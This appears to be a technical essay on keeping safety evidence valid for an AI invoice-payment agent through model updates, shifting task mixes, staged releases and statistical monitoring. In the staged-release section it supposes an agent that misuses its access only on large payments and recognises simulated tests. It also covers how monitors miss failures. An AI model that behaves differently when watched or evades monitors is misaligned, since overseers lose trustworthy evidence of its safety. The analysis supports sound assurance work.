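Some agents change even when the developer hasn't released an update. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reviews agents that modify their own model, memory, tools or working procedures, and reports that safety declined with each kind of change. One agent that operates a computer through its screen completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. In other experiments, agents with experience only of harmless tasks became easier to attack on later high-risk ones. If the invoice agent saves notes about suppliers, its behaviour may therefore change between the developer's updates, so the company should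 test it both with its saved notes and with an empty memory.

Based on these results, 90% confidence that a given update is no worse than the previous version looks optimistic for failures as rare as unauthorised payments. Building a track record of successful updates would also take too many tasks.

### Which evidence an update leaves intact

Some of the company's evidence does not depend on the model. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose attaching to each item of evidence a list of everything used to produce it, with version numbers. When an engineer changes anything on a list, software can flag every item of evidence that used the old version. Their example is a system that monitors a truck's fuel level. If an engineer merged two parts of its program, the software would flag an earlier analysis showing that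 the program could not get stuck in a loop.

For the invoice agent, such lists might give the following result after a model update:

| Evidence | What went into it | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run of 300,000 test tasks | Model, instructions, tools, simulator, test mail | Out of date |
| Detector's sensitivity, measured with planted failures | Grader, reviewers, failures typical of the old version | Repeat |
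| Verification of the code that blocks unlisted accounts | The code and the list | Still valid |
| The clerks' own failure rate | An audit of the clerks' work | Still valid |
| Share of each kind of task | Company mail | Still valid while the mix stays the same |

The lists have to include indirect inputs. If the company derived its estimate of the agent's yearly losses from the clean run, that estimate is out of date too, even though nobody used the model to calculate it. Jaradat and colleagues had not yet built or tested such a tool. It would also need accurate version numbers, which a supplier doesn't provide if it changes a rented model without notice.

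### How regulators treat updates

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess them against its requirements before selling them or putting them into use. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a later change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

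These rules do not yet apply. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not processing supplier invoices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a new medical device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which Littlewood and colleagues cite as an example of a "no worse" argument. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have also been able to submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without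 a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

An invoice company could use this approach by settling its replay tasks, planted failures and pass marks before it sees the new version. Describing the change in advance would be harder, because a company that rents a general-purpose model may learn only that a new version is coming, while a device maker that retrains its own software on more scans can say what will be different.

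Neither system specifies how much confidence should carry over after an update, but the American law has a useful safeguard against gradual decline. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change control plan must use the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not one later changed under the plan. The invoice company could likewise keep one well-tested version as a fixed reference. If it can be 90% sure that the third update is no worse than that reference, its guaranteed confidence is 85%, compared with 65% if it only compares each version with the one before. That 90% is harder to justify the more the new version differs from the reference, and the company can only run the comparison if the developer keeps the old model available.

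## Reusing evidence when the tasks change

An agent can become less safe without an update if people give it different work. Suppose the invoice company has completed 300,000 trials without a failure, and 1% of them, or 3,000, were requests to change a supplier's bank details. By the 3/n rule, the agent's failure rate on these requests could be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 1% of the work, they could lead to up to 1 failure in 100,000 tasks, which is the entire tolerable rate. If they grow to 10% of the work, they could lead to up to 1 failure in 10,000 tasks, ten times that rate.

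The true rate may well be lower. With the failure rates assumed earlier (one in 2,000 for bank detail requests and one in a million for routine payments), the same growth would raise the overall rate from 0.6 to 5.1 in 100,000. The company can't tell which case it is in, because an agent with those rates has a 17% chance of completing all 300,000 trials without a failure.

After a clean run, the upper bound for any new mix is about

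3 × the largest value of (new share ÷ clean trials of that kind)

In the worst case, all the failures are in the kind of task with the fewest trials relative to its share of the work. Here that is bank detail requests, which make up 10% of the work and had 3,000 trials.

The company can therefore prepare for a change by running more trials of the tasks that might become common. If the agent handled 297,000 routine payments and 30,000 bank detail requests without a failure, the company's claim would hold for any mix in which bank detail requests make up between 1% and 10% of the work. This takes only 9% more trials than the original test.

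### A kind of task that nobody has tested

Now suppose the company also lets the agent pay employees' expense claims, which become 1% of its work. With no trials on expense claims, the company can't rule out that the agent fails on every one, so they could add as many as 1 failure per 100 tasks.

One option is to let failures on expense claims make up half of the tolerable overall failure rate. The agent may then fail on at most 1 claim in 2,000, which takes about 6,000 clean trials to show. Failures on the other 99% of the work must stay within the other half, and showing that takes about 593,000 clean trials, nearly twice as many as the company has.

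Most of that extra testing is avoidable. Adding two separate upper bounds assumes that the agent is as bad as the evidence allows at both kinds of work at once, but an agent that bad would be very unlikely to have a clean record on both. By the formula above, 3,000 clean expense claims are enough if the company keeps its existing 300,000 trials. At 20 a day, those claims would take 150 days to arrive in live use, but the company could run them in simulation much sooner. The result holds only while expense claims make up at most 1% of the work.

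### Reweighting old results

When a test has produced some failures, the company can estimate the failure rate under a new mix by reweighting. Each old trial counts more or less depending on how the share of its kind has changed:

weight = new share ÷ old share

If bank detail requests grow from 1% to 10% of the work, reweighting counts each old trial of that kind ten times and each trial with a routine payment message 0.91 times. If the agent files 2% of routine payment messages and 10% of bank detail requests in the wrong folder, the error rate is 2.1% under the old mix and 2.8% under the new one.

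The reweighted estimate is less precise because 10% of the new work is represented by only 3,000 old trials. Its random error is about 0.06 percentage points, twice that of a fresh sample of 300,000 tasks. Statisticians often describe the loss by an effective sample size:

N ÷ Σ (new share² ÷ old share) = 300,000 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 165,000

Zhao recommends checking this number, any extreme weights and any gaps in coverage before relying on old results. Extreme weights matter most when the run had no failures. Reweighting zero failures still gives zero, and treating the run as 165,000 ordinary trials would give an upper bound of 1 in 55,000 on the failure rate. The correct bound is 1 in 10,000, because all the undetected risk may lie in the tasks that now have a weight of ten.

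Reweighting fails for expense claims because their old share was zero, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. If an analyst leaves them out and reweights the rest, the result describes only 99% of the work. Zhao points out that weighting cannot replace observations of tasks that the test excluded.

The gap is harder to notice if the company files expense claims under the broad label "payments". The calculation then runs normally, on the false assumption that the agent handles both kinds of payment equally well. Even small differences can matter. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Narrower labels reduce this problem but leave fewer trials under each label.

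### A bound that covers any change

The total variation distance gives a bound that requires no testing by kind of task. It is half the sum of the changes in share, ignoring their signs:

TV = ½ Σ |w′ᵢ − wᵢ|

The total variation distance (TV) between the old and new task distributions is the fraction of the work that has shifted from one kind to another. At worst, the agent always succeeded on the work that disappeared and always fails on the work that replaced it, so the failure rate can't rise by more than TV.

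When bank detail requests grow from 1% to 10% of tasks, TV is 0.09, so the bound allows a failure rate of about 9%, or 9,000 times the tolerable rate. For the bound to add no more than the tolerable rate, the mix could shift by only one task in 100,000, or one task every 50 days. The company couldn't detect a shift that small, because a 1% share estimated from 300,000 tasks has a random error of about 18 in 100,000.

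The bound is so loose because it allows for failure rates of up to 100%. If the company knows that the agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 on every kind of task, it can multiply TV by that rate, which limits the increase to 9 in 100,000. The largest weight gives a similar limit more simply. If no kind of task has become more than ten times as common, the overall failure rate can't have grown more than tenfold. But neither method helps with a new kind of task that nobody has tested. For expense claims, TV is 0.01, and the failure rate could rise by the full 1 in 100.

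### How better agents change their own work

People tend to give more work to an agent that has done well, so a good safety record can itself change the task mix. The best measurements come from coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and sorted each by its main purpose:

| Purpose of session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
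|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

These changes alone amount to a total variation distance of at least 17 percentage points in seven months. The largest weight is about 2. If no other kind of session grew faster and the agent's failure rate on each kind stayed the same, the overall failure rate would at most have roughly doubled between October and April.

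That second condition is doubtful because the tasks within each kind also changed, which reweighting by purpose would miss. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The increase was about 43% for building software and about 32% for fixing it. These are rough estimates of value, not risk, but more valuable work probably gives an agent more opportunity to do harm.

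Users also let the agent work for longer without stopping. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works between a user's instruction and its next stop. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least 25 minutes or so in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so an ordinary sample of sessions could easily miss the change. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests changes in how people used the agent contributed to it. For the invoice agent, doubling the actions per task would double the failure rate per task if each action stayed equally risky.

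Users also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching it.

Developers add new tools at the same time. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that edit files, send money or otherwise change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the starting share at 24%. Neither source measured how often agents used the tools after download.

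The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. One such tool can add more kinds of task than a company could list, let alone test. Stein also found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, where the stakes are higher.

Users sometimes widen an agent's access on their own. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for the agent. People who post about their agents are probably more adventurous than most. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work situations. People who trusted the AI more wanted to automate more, but many still wanted to approve its work or make the final decision.

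Tasks do not always become riskier over time. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, personal use rose from 35% to 42% as casual users joined. PPC Land reports that the average wage in the occupations associated with users' tasks fell from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. When a product attracts many new users, its average task may become easier even as its most experienced users give it harder ones.

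Much of the change is also in how often known tasks occur. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that work on Claude.ai had become more diverse, but almost all of the tasks had appeared in its earlier data. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months. This is encouraging for reusing evidence, since reweighting can account for a change in shares. But Anthropic sorts work by a standard catalogue of occupational tasks, and an agent may handle two jobs under the same heading very differently.

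Attackers choose the tasks an agent is most likely to fail, so their requests don't follow any natural mix. If the invoice agent accepts one in 2,000 fraudulent requests to change bank details, fraudsters who send 100 a day will succeed about 18 times a year, and more often once they learn which wordings work. Zhao concludes that an average failure rate under ordinary use can't establish security, which also requires adversarial tests and worst-case reasoning. For the invoice agent, this means planning for its failure rate on the most effective request a fraudster could send.

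### Borrowing evidence from similar tasks

When the company has few trials of one kind, it may want to use results from similar kinds. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues developed HIP-LLM, a method of doing this for language models, in November 2025. It groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into narrower kinds. If the model succeeds on C of N tasks of one kind, its estimated success rate on that kind is

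(C + νμ) ÷ (N + ν)

where μ is the typical success rate in the domain and ν is the number of trials that this typical rate counts for. With thousands of trials, the model's own results dominate. With none, the estimate is simply μ. HIP-LLM then combines the estimates according to the share of each kind. Because assessors rarely know what to assume about μ and ν, the method tries a range of assumptions and reports a range of answers.

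Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding datasets and two reading datasets. They had no records of real use, so they took the task mix from the sizes of the datasets and then varied it. Weighting the scores on the two reading tests shows how much the mix can matter:

| Share of the harder reading test | GPT-4o succeeds | Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
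| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

A user with mostly easy reading tasks would hardly notice a difference between the models, but with mostly hard ones, GPT-4o fails nearly three times as often. Before the experiments, the researchers suggested that general-purpose models might be less sensitive to the mix of easy and hard tasks than specialised ones. They tested no specialised models, but GPT-4o's results show that a general-purpose model can be very sensitive to it.

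GPT-4o's results also show the danger of borrowing evidence from similar tasks. Both reading tests belong to the same domain, but someone who had run only the easier one and assumed similar performance on the other would have expected a failure rate of 9%, when the actual rate was 45%. The invoice company has tested routine payments 297,000 times without a failure. If it assumes that expense claims are equally safe, the most they could add to its overall failure rate falls from 1 in 100 tasks to about 1 in 10 million, but that reduction depends entirely on an untested assumption.

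HIP-LLM also did not clearly improve accuracy. In a simulation with 1,900 trials, a known success rate of 58.6% and the correct task mix, its error was between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, depending on the prior assumptions. A simple method that borrowed nothing was off by 0.8 points. A simulation with 19,000 trials also showed no clear advantage, and its figures contain a mistake. In two cases, the reported range for HIP-LLM's median lies entirely below its 90% interval, which is impossible.

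HIP-LLM's main benefit is that assessors can keep results for each kind of task and recombine them for different users, while stating how much the conclusions depend on prior belief. But its experiments had failure rates of about 9% to 58%, and the method assumes a fresh session for each task. Nobody has therefore shown that it works for rare failures by agents.

### Whether "general-purpose" can be an operating domain

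In November 2026, Zhao argued that a reliability claim should always name the users and conditions of use. Two companies can run identical software and have different failure rates because one sends it failure-causing inputs more often. The article presents no new data, and its main example of a changing task mix is the GPT-4o result from HIP-LLM, which Zhao helped develop. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence. The argument is still sound because it follows from how the overall failure rate is calculated from the task mix.

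In Zhao's invented example of a billing service, the estimated rate of severe failures is 1.8%, but the service does not meet its limit of 2.5% because the upper bound is 2.9%. The same service could meet that limit for customers with simpler disputes.

A developer could try to avoid this dependence by claiming an average failure rate across all its customers. Suppose it has 100 customers of equal size, of which 99 have a failure rate of 0.5 in 100,000 and one has a rate of 50 in 100,000. The average is just under 1 in 100,000. A regulator could use that average to estimate total harm, but a buyer couldn't tell from it whether the agent is safe for its own work. The average also depends on how customers reach the model. In an earlier Economic Index report, Anthropic found that businesses connecting their own software to Claude used it to automate work in 77% of cases, compared with about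 50% on Claude.ai.

To make the stronger claim that the agent meets the limit for any mix of tasks, the developer would need about 300,000 clean trials for each kind of task, since a customer might use the agent for only one kind. For 50 kinds, that is 15 million trials, or more than 20 years of the invoice agent's work. The developer would also need a complete list of the kinds, which is impossible for an agent that can do whatever users ask.

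Calling an agent "general-purpose" doesn't set the limits that a safety claim needs. Each use needs its own claim, though not necessarily an entirely new test. A developer could publish the number of trials and failures for each kind of task, with the model version, tools and permissions. A buyer could weight those results by its own task mix, then test only the kinds of task with too little evidence. This would work only if the buyer used the same configuration and its tasks resembled the developer's. Zhao also recommends recording the date of the task mix, its uncertainty and any gaps in coverage, but leaves a full method for agents to future research.

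The invoice company could make a second claim covering expense reports and reuse much of its evidence about supplier payments. If it instead gives the agent a browser and lets staff ask for anything, it no longer has a list of tasks to check the developer's results against.

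## Releasing in stages and testing during use

A company that can't test an agent on every task beforehand can give it a small share of the real work and add more if nothing goes wrong. Software engineers call this first stage a canary release. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a support system whose operators give each new version 1–5% of the work at first and watch measures such as its error rate and how often it hands a conversation to a person.

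A limited stage reduces the number of failures and the size of each one. Suppose a new version of the invoice agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, 100 times the tolerable rate. At full volume it would fail twice a day, and each wrong payment could be as large as $50,000. If it handled only 5% of the work, with a $500 payment limit, it would fail about once every ten days and lose at most $500 per wrong payment. The payment limit does not reduce the harm from disclosures, since an agent that pays only small invoices can still leak the whole price list.

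The company learns from these failures only because they happen to real suppliers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENT-RISK* that a live trial exposes users to the risk under assessment. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes how uncertainty about the safety of driverless cars makes large-scale deployment hard to justify, even though only large-scale deployment can resolve that uncertainty.

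The company should at least decide in advance what would end the stage. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit stop condition, a named authority who can stop the release, and a ban on the agent changing itself during the stage. The company should also split tasks between the old and new versions at random, because the new version will look safer than it is if clerks pick easy suppliers for it.

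### How far a clean stage carries

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how large the next stage can be. In the process they call "confidence bootstrapping", a little confidence in the system's safety justifies a short period of operation, and if that period is safe, the added confidence justifies more operation. Each stage supports a claim only about a limited amount of further work, such as a 95% chance that the next 10,000 tasks will have no failures.

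The simplest version starts from the probability P that the agent has no fault that could cause a failure in this work. Let x be the chance that a faulty agent would have got through the work so far without failing. If the next stage is k times as long as all the clean work so far, the chance that it brings no failure is at least the smallest value, over all possible x, of

[P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] ÷ [P + (1 − P)x]

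If P is 82% and the next stage equals all the work so far, the least favourable x is just under one half, and the result is 95%. The table applies Bishop and colleagues' results to a company that starts from 1,000 clean tasks and wants 95% confidence in each stage:

| Prior confidence that the agent has no relevant fault | Next stage ÷ all clean work so far | Stages needed to reach 300,000 tasks |
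|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 32 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 15 |
| 82% | 1 | 9 |
| 92% | 5 | 4 |

After a clean run, an assessor with no prior knowledge would give only an even chance that another run of the same length will be clean, so much of the confidence here comes from the prior belief. The risks of the separate stages add up, but their total can't exceed the initial doubt, so with 82% prior confidence, the chance of at least one failure across all stages is at most 18%.

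A growing workload uses up the next stage sooner. If k is 5 and the volume stays constant, two clean months support another ten. But if the volume grows steadily from zero, the total work done by time t grows with t², and the supported period is only

(√(k + 1) − 1) × t ≈ 1.45t

so two clean months support just under three more.

Bishop and colleagues think it is plausible to believe that a simple safety monitor has no faults, but not that a complex system relying on machine learning has none. For a complex system, an assessor can start from a belief that the failure rate is very low, but this limits the length of the failure-free stage the assessor can claim with confidence. Suppose the invoice company believes only that its agent fails at most once in a million tasks. An agent at exactly that rate has a 5% chance of failing within about 51,000 tasks, or about 26 days of work. The company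 can't claim 95% confidence in a longer failure-free stage, however long the agent's clean record, unless other evidence supports a lower rate.

The early stages are also the most dangerous per task. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident per 10 million flights and the other 10% have one per 100. A passenger on the first flight of a new model faces an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. After many safe flights the risk is lower, because a bad model would probably have crashed by then.

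*SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a seminar talk about driverless vehicles, argues that this kind of bootstrapping and phased releases of updates both expose the public to undue risk. It proposes basing expansion on the strength of the safety case instead of on accident-free testing. The objection is strongest when little evidence supports the prior belief. A company that is only 50% sure its agent has no relevant fault can follow every step of the calculation and still have an even chance of causing a failure.

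Each stage must also resemble the one before. During Waymo's gradual expansion, freeway construction zones differed too much from earlier conditions. Waymo suspended freeway driving because of a few specific incidents rather than a calculated failure rate, and it could withdraw only that part of its service because the problems were limited to one kind of driving.

### Checking the results as they arrive

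In the simplest version of bootstrapping, a single failure removes all confidence in the system. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, but even an acceptable system eventually fails. An invoice agent that fails at exactly the tolerable rate has a 10% chance of failing within its first 10,000 tasks and a 50% chance within 70,000. The company therefore needs a rule that allows for a few failures.

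An organization might calculate the usual 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate every day and approve the agent as soon as the bound drops to the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000. The agent could first pass after 300,000 tasks without a failure, and then after longer runs with one, two or three failures. An agent that fails at exactly the tolerable rate has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points but an 11% chance of passing at one of the four, because each gives it another chance to pass by luck. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that somebody who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to get a false positive eventually.

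*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on an AI grader. After each new score, Li reran a standard 5% test of whether the grader's scores had moved away from human ones. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Sequential tests are designed to allow for repeated checking. Abraham Wald's classic test, published in 1945, compares two failure rates. Suppose the invoice company calls an agent good if it fails once in a million tasks and bad if it fails once in 100,000, and tolerates a 5% chance of error in each direction. The company keeps a running likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the results are under the good rate than under the bad one. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean task multiplies it by about 1.000009, and each failure divides it by 10. The company accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 and rejects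 it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

With no failures, acceptance takes

ln 19 ÷ 0.000009 ≈ 327,000 tasks

Each failure postpones it by

ln 10 ÷ 0.000009 ≈ 256,000 tasks

Two failures divide the ratio by 100. They lead to rejection only if both occur within about the first 184,500 tasks, because by then the clean tasks have raised the ratio by a factor of 100 ÷ 19.

| Failures so far | Accept after | Reject if the latest failure came within |
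|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327,000 tasks | – |
| 1 | 583,000 | – |
| 2 | 839,000 | the first 184,500 tasks |
| 3 | 1,095,000 | the first 440,000 |

The good agent passes this test about 98% of the time, compared with 74% for the earlier test that allowed no failures in 300,000 tasks. Reaching a verdict takes an average of about 417,000 tasks, or seven months, for the good agent and about 240,000 tasks for the bad agent, which has caused two or three failures by then. The 5% error rates apply only to the two failure rates the company named. An agent with half the tolerable rate lies between them, and the test would reject it more than half the time.

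*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same sequential test to check whether a changed AI agent has got worse. A fixed-length test needs about 109 trials to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. The sequential test averages about 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. However, these failure rates are thousands of times higher than the invoice company's.

### Tests that can stop at any time

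Wald's guarantee holds only if the company follows his stopping rule. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns that the guarantee is lost if a team watches a dashboard and stops when the result looks good. The company also breaks the rule if an update ends the test early or a worried director extends it.

Anytime-valid methods remain correct whenever and for whatever reason testing stops. They work like a series of bets. The company starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each task that the agent's failure rate is below the tolerable rate. The odds are set so that the company can't expect to make money if the failure rate is at or above the tolerable rate. In that case, the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching $20 is evidence at the 5% level that the failure rate is below the tolerable rate.

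The likelihood ratio from Wald's test can serve as the bettor's wealth. It reaches 20 after about 333,000 clean tasks, only 2% later than it reaches Wald's threshold of 19. Waiting until it reaches 20 lets the company check the results every day, pause and resume the test, or continue past the planned end.

At least one such method has run on commercial AI services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that typically sends a model the same short prompts every few hours and accumulates evidence that its answers have changed. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model at its developer, Moonshot, showed no change. In December, the monitor flagged a change in a model hosted by another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it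 had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The monitor detects changes in behaviour whether or not they are harmful, so an alarm would give the invoice company a reason to test again.

In an experiment, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many from an AI grader to monitor a question-answering model as the questions got harder. The error rate passed its limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, and a comparison method's alarm came at about step 530, so even a valid alarm can come long after the danger begins.

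Li used a fixed set of human-labelled answers to find out whether the AI system or its grader had changed. The grader rescores these answers at regular intervals, and because the answers stay the same, their scores can change only if the grader does. The method caught a silent change of grader version in all 60 runs. Li also simulated a decline confined to one topic, which a monitor detected when it tracked each topic separately but never when it pooled all topics. The invoice company should likewise monitor bank detail requests separately from routine payments.

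"Anytime-valid" methods allow repeated checking of the results, but only if their assumptions hold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested such methods on real streams of forecasts. One family of detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested, because the data did not meet the methods' assumptions. The automatic response to those alarms then did further damage. The paper recommends running any monitor on clean data first and publishing how often it raises an alarm.

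### Warnings that come before failures

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators, which count the harm itself, from leading indicators, which may warn of it. For the invoice agent, leading indicators could include the share of bank detail requests, the tools the agent calls, and near misses such as payments that a filter blocks.

Suppose bank detail requests grow from 1% to 2% of the work. By the earlier arithmetic, failures would rise from about four a year to eight, and the company might need years to notice. But the requests would rise from 20 a day to 40, which would be clear within two days.

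Near misses can also give an early warning. If the filter blocks 100 improper payments for every one that gets through, and the agent makes one improper payment in 100,000 tasks, the company sees two blocked payments a day. It could detect a doubling of that rate within about two weeks.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends withdrawing a new version if unusual patterns of tool calls or signs of leaked data appear during a staged release. After release, it recommends running new tests when tool calls change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that change can come from the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, users' feedback or the rules on what it refuses. A company that monitors only one of these can miss changes in the others, but each added monitor raises the chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent monitors, each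 with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The company can keep the combined chance at or below 5% by raising each monitor's betting threshold from 20 to 400.

Using a leading indicator also requires evidence that it is related to harm. The number of blocked payments may rise because clumsy fraudsters send more requests, or because the company tightened the filter. It may fall because fraudsters have found a wording that gets past the filter. The disengagement counts for driverless cars had a similar problem.

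The invoice company could weaken the agent's instructions in simulation and check whether near misses and unauthorised payments rise together. If they do, an increase in near misses is a good reason to pause. A low number of near misses is still weak evidence of safety, because some failures may happen without a near miss first.

### What a staged release can miss

Some failures take time to develop. If the agent keeps notes on suppliers, an error it records in the first week may do no harm until a large invoice arrives in the tenth week. Other failures may occur only during the year-end rush, so a stage that runs in May would miss them.

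Other failures depend on scale. A pilot with ten agents would probably not have produced anything like the coordinated attack on Hugging Face. Fraudsters also have little reason to study an agent that can pay only $500, so they may attack only after the company raises the limit.

The agent may behave differently when more is at stake. If it would misuse its access only for payments above $10,000, a stage limited to smaller payments can't reveal this, however long it lasts. The company could include simulated large payments, but the agent might recognise the test.

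Going back to the old version restores the software, but it doesn't recover money that was sent or a secret that was leaked. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that splitting traffic between the old and new versions may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents. An agent that makes payments needs limits on its actions in place before a failure, because a rollback comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

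The biggest practical difficulty is time. At 5% of the company's volume, or 100 tasks a day, 327,000 clean tasks take nine years. Even at full volume they take 164 days, but an update restarts the count every 60 days. Some changes are also unannounced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details.

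After 60 days at full volume without a failure, the company's imaginary dollar grows to only about $2.90. An agent that fails at the tolerable rate has a one in three chance of failing twice in that time and being rejected. An agent that fails ten times as often would be rejected after about ten days on average, if somebody noticed both failures. Staged release is therefore much better at catching a very bad version than at showing that a version meets the company's limit.

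## Adding limits, checks and other evidence to the test results

If a version of the invoice agent works for 60 days without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 40,000. The company wants a bound of 1 in 100,000 but can't test any version for longer, so it has to change what the tests need to show. It can reduce how much money each failure loses, check the agent's work before any payment goes out, or use evidence other than a count of trials.

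### Making failures cheaper

The limit of 1 in 100,000 came from a yearly loss that the company could bear, about $110,000, and an average harm of $15,000 per failure. If the average harm falls, the same loss allows more failures:

tolerable rate = tolerable yearly loss ÷ (tasks a year × average harm)

| Average harm per failure | Failures allowed a year | Tolerable rate | Clean tasks needed | Days at full volume |
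|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 7 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 |
| $6,000 | 18 | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 | 60 |
| $1,500 | 73 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 |

The company could lower the average by capping each payment and sending larger invoices to a clerk. Ordinary software outside the agent has to enforce the cap, because an agent that makes unauthorised payments may also ignore an instruction to keep them small. The cap should also cover each supplier's daily total, or a fraudster who has fooled the agent could collect $20,000 in ten payments of $2,000.

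Disclosures limit how far a payment cap can help. If one failure in five is a disclosure that costs $15,000, the average harm per failure is at least $3,000 even if wrong payments cost nothing, so the tolerable failure rate can't exceed 1 in 20,000. Some costs depend on the number of failures rather than their size. Seventy-three wrong payments a year mean 73 investigations, and auditors may object to that number however small the sums are.

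Delaying payments makes some mistakes reversible. If the company holds every payment for two days and staff stop three out of four wrong ones in that time, the agent can make four wrong payments in 100,000 tasks and still cause only one irreversible loss. Showing that the agent makes no more than four takes 75,000 tasks without a wrong payment, or 38 days. But many wrong payments take far longer than two days to discover.

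The company can also take away permissions that the agent doesn't need. If the agent doesn't need the price list, for example, blocking its access prevents it from leaking the list. In October 2026 three US government agencies published voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise limiting an agent's access to the information, systems and tools its tasks require, and allowing network connections only to listed addresses. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices cover the training and evaluation of new models, but the same advice suits an office agent.

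In the earlier task-mix example, requests to change bank details made up 1% of the work and accounted for more than 80% of the failures. If clerks take over those 20 requests a day, the agent's failure rate drops from 0.6 to 0.1 in 100,000. The test still takes 300,000 tasks, but the agent's chance of completing them without a failure rises from 17% to 74%. The clerks will make mistakes on those requests too, and a claim about the whole payment process would have to include those mistakes.

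### Checking payments before they go out

Suppose the agent attempts a wrong payment or disclosure in at most 1 task in 1,000, and a separate check misses at most 1 in 100 of those attempts. If the check is no more likely to miss the agent's failures than any others, the combined failure rate is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

To support each figure at 95% confidence, the company needs 3,000 clean tasks and 300 planted failures, all of which the check must catch. To keep the risk that at least one bound is wrong to 5%, it needs about 3,700 clean tasks and 370 planted failures. The agent handles 3,700 tasks in less than two days.

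This saving is so large that it deserves suspicion. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the second is the check's miss rate on the failures this agent actually produces. Say that the check always misses 10% of them, because whatever misleads the agent also misleads the check, and misses 1 in 100 of the rest. Then the combined rate is

1/1,000 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 10.9 in 100,000

The agent would cause about 80 failures a year instead of seven. Making the check perfect on the other 90% would only lower the rate to 10 in 100,000. Adding two more checks with the same weakness would not lower it below that either.

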